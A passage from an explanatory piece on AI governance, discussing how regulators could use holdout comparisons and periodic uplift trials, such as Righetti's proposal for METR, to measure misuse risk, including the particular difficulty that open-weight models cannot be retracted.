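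This comparison estimates the combined effect of a year's updates but can't show which update caused harm. The company could instead start a new holdout each quarter and follow people for three months. Only about 0.125% of them would need emergency care in that time, so each holdout could reliably detect a rise of about 40%, but not the 20% rise that a full year would reveal. A regulator has to choose between detecting smaller effects over a year and measuring each quarter's updates separately.

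Uplift trials for dangerous misuse also take longer than release schedules allow. In an essay for METR, Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes separating such trials from the release schedule. Researchers would run large trials perhaps twice a year, each testing several models together, and developers would keep running quick benchmarks on every model. The trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can actually do.

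Suppose one trial finds that a model scoring 60 on a biology benchmark raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, and the next finds that a model scoring 80 raises it by 10. A new model scores 85. A straight line through the two results predicts a gain of 12 points, which gives the developer a reason to strengthen its safeguards before the next trial. But a straight line fits any two points, so these results can't show whether the gain rises steadily with the score. It could jump once a model can guide someone through the hardest step. Learning whether benchmark scores reliably predict the gain would take several trials.

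The first trial took long enough that running two a year would require overlapping teams, at least until the trials became faster. At Active Site's price, two trials would together cost less than $4 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the funding or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. An institute with its own budget could more easily publish results that companies dislike.

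Regular trials should also lead to decisions. A regulator could state in advance that developers must tighten their filters within a month if a trial shows a gain of more than 15 percentage points. Righetti adds that developers should build and test such filters before a trial shows they are needed, because development can take months.

Under Righetti's plan, a dangerous model might be on sale for a few months before a trial reveals the danger. That may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can add safeguards later, but not for models whose mistakes nobody can reverse. The clearest case is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A participant in NIST's workshops called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

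No provider has complete usage logs for an open-weight model or can ensure that some users stay on an older version. Cloud companies that host the model could supply their logs and keep some customers on an older version, but people who want to avoid monitoring can run it on their own computers. Researchers can still run a trial without the developer's records by recruiting volunteers and giving a random half of them the model on a supplied laptop. For the most capable open-weight models, regulators could require an uplift trial before release. This would set the developer months behind competitors, a serious loss if the model turns out to be harmless, so the rule makes most sense where earlier trials have found that weaker models give substantial help.
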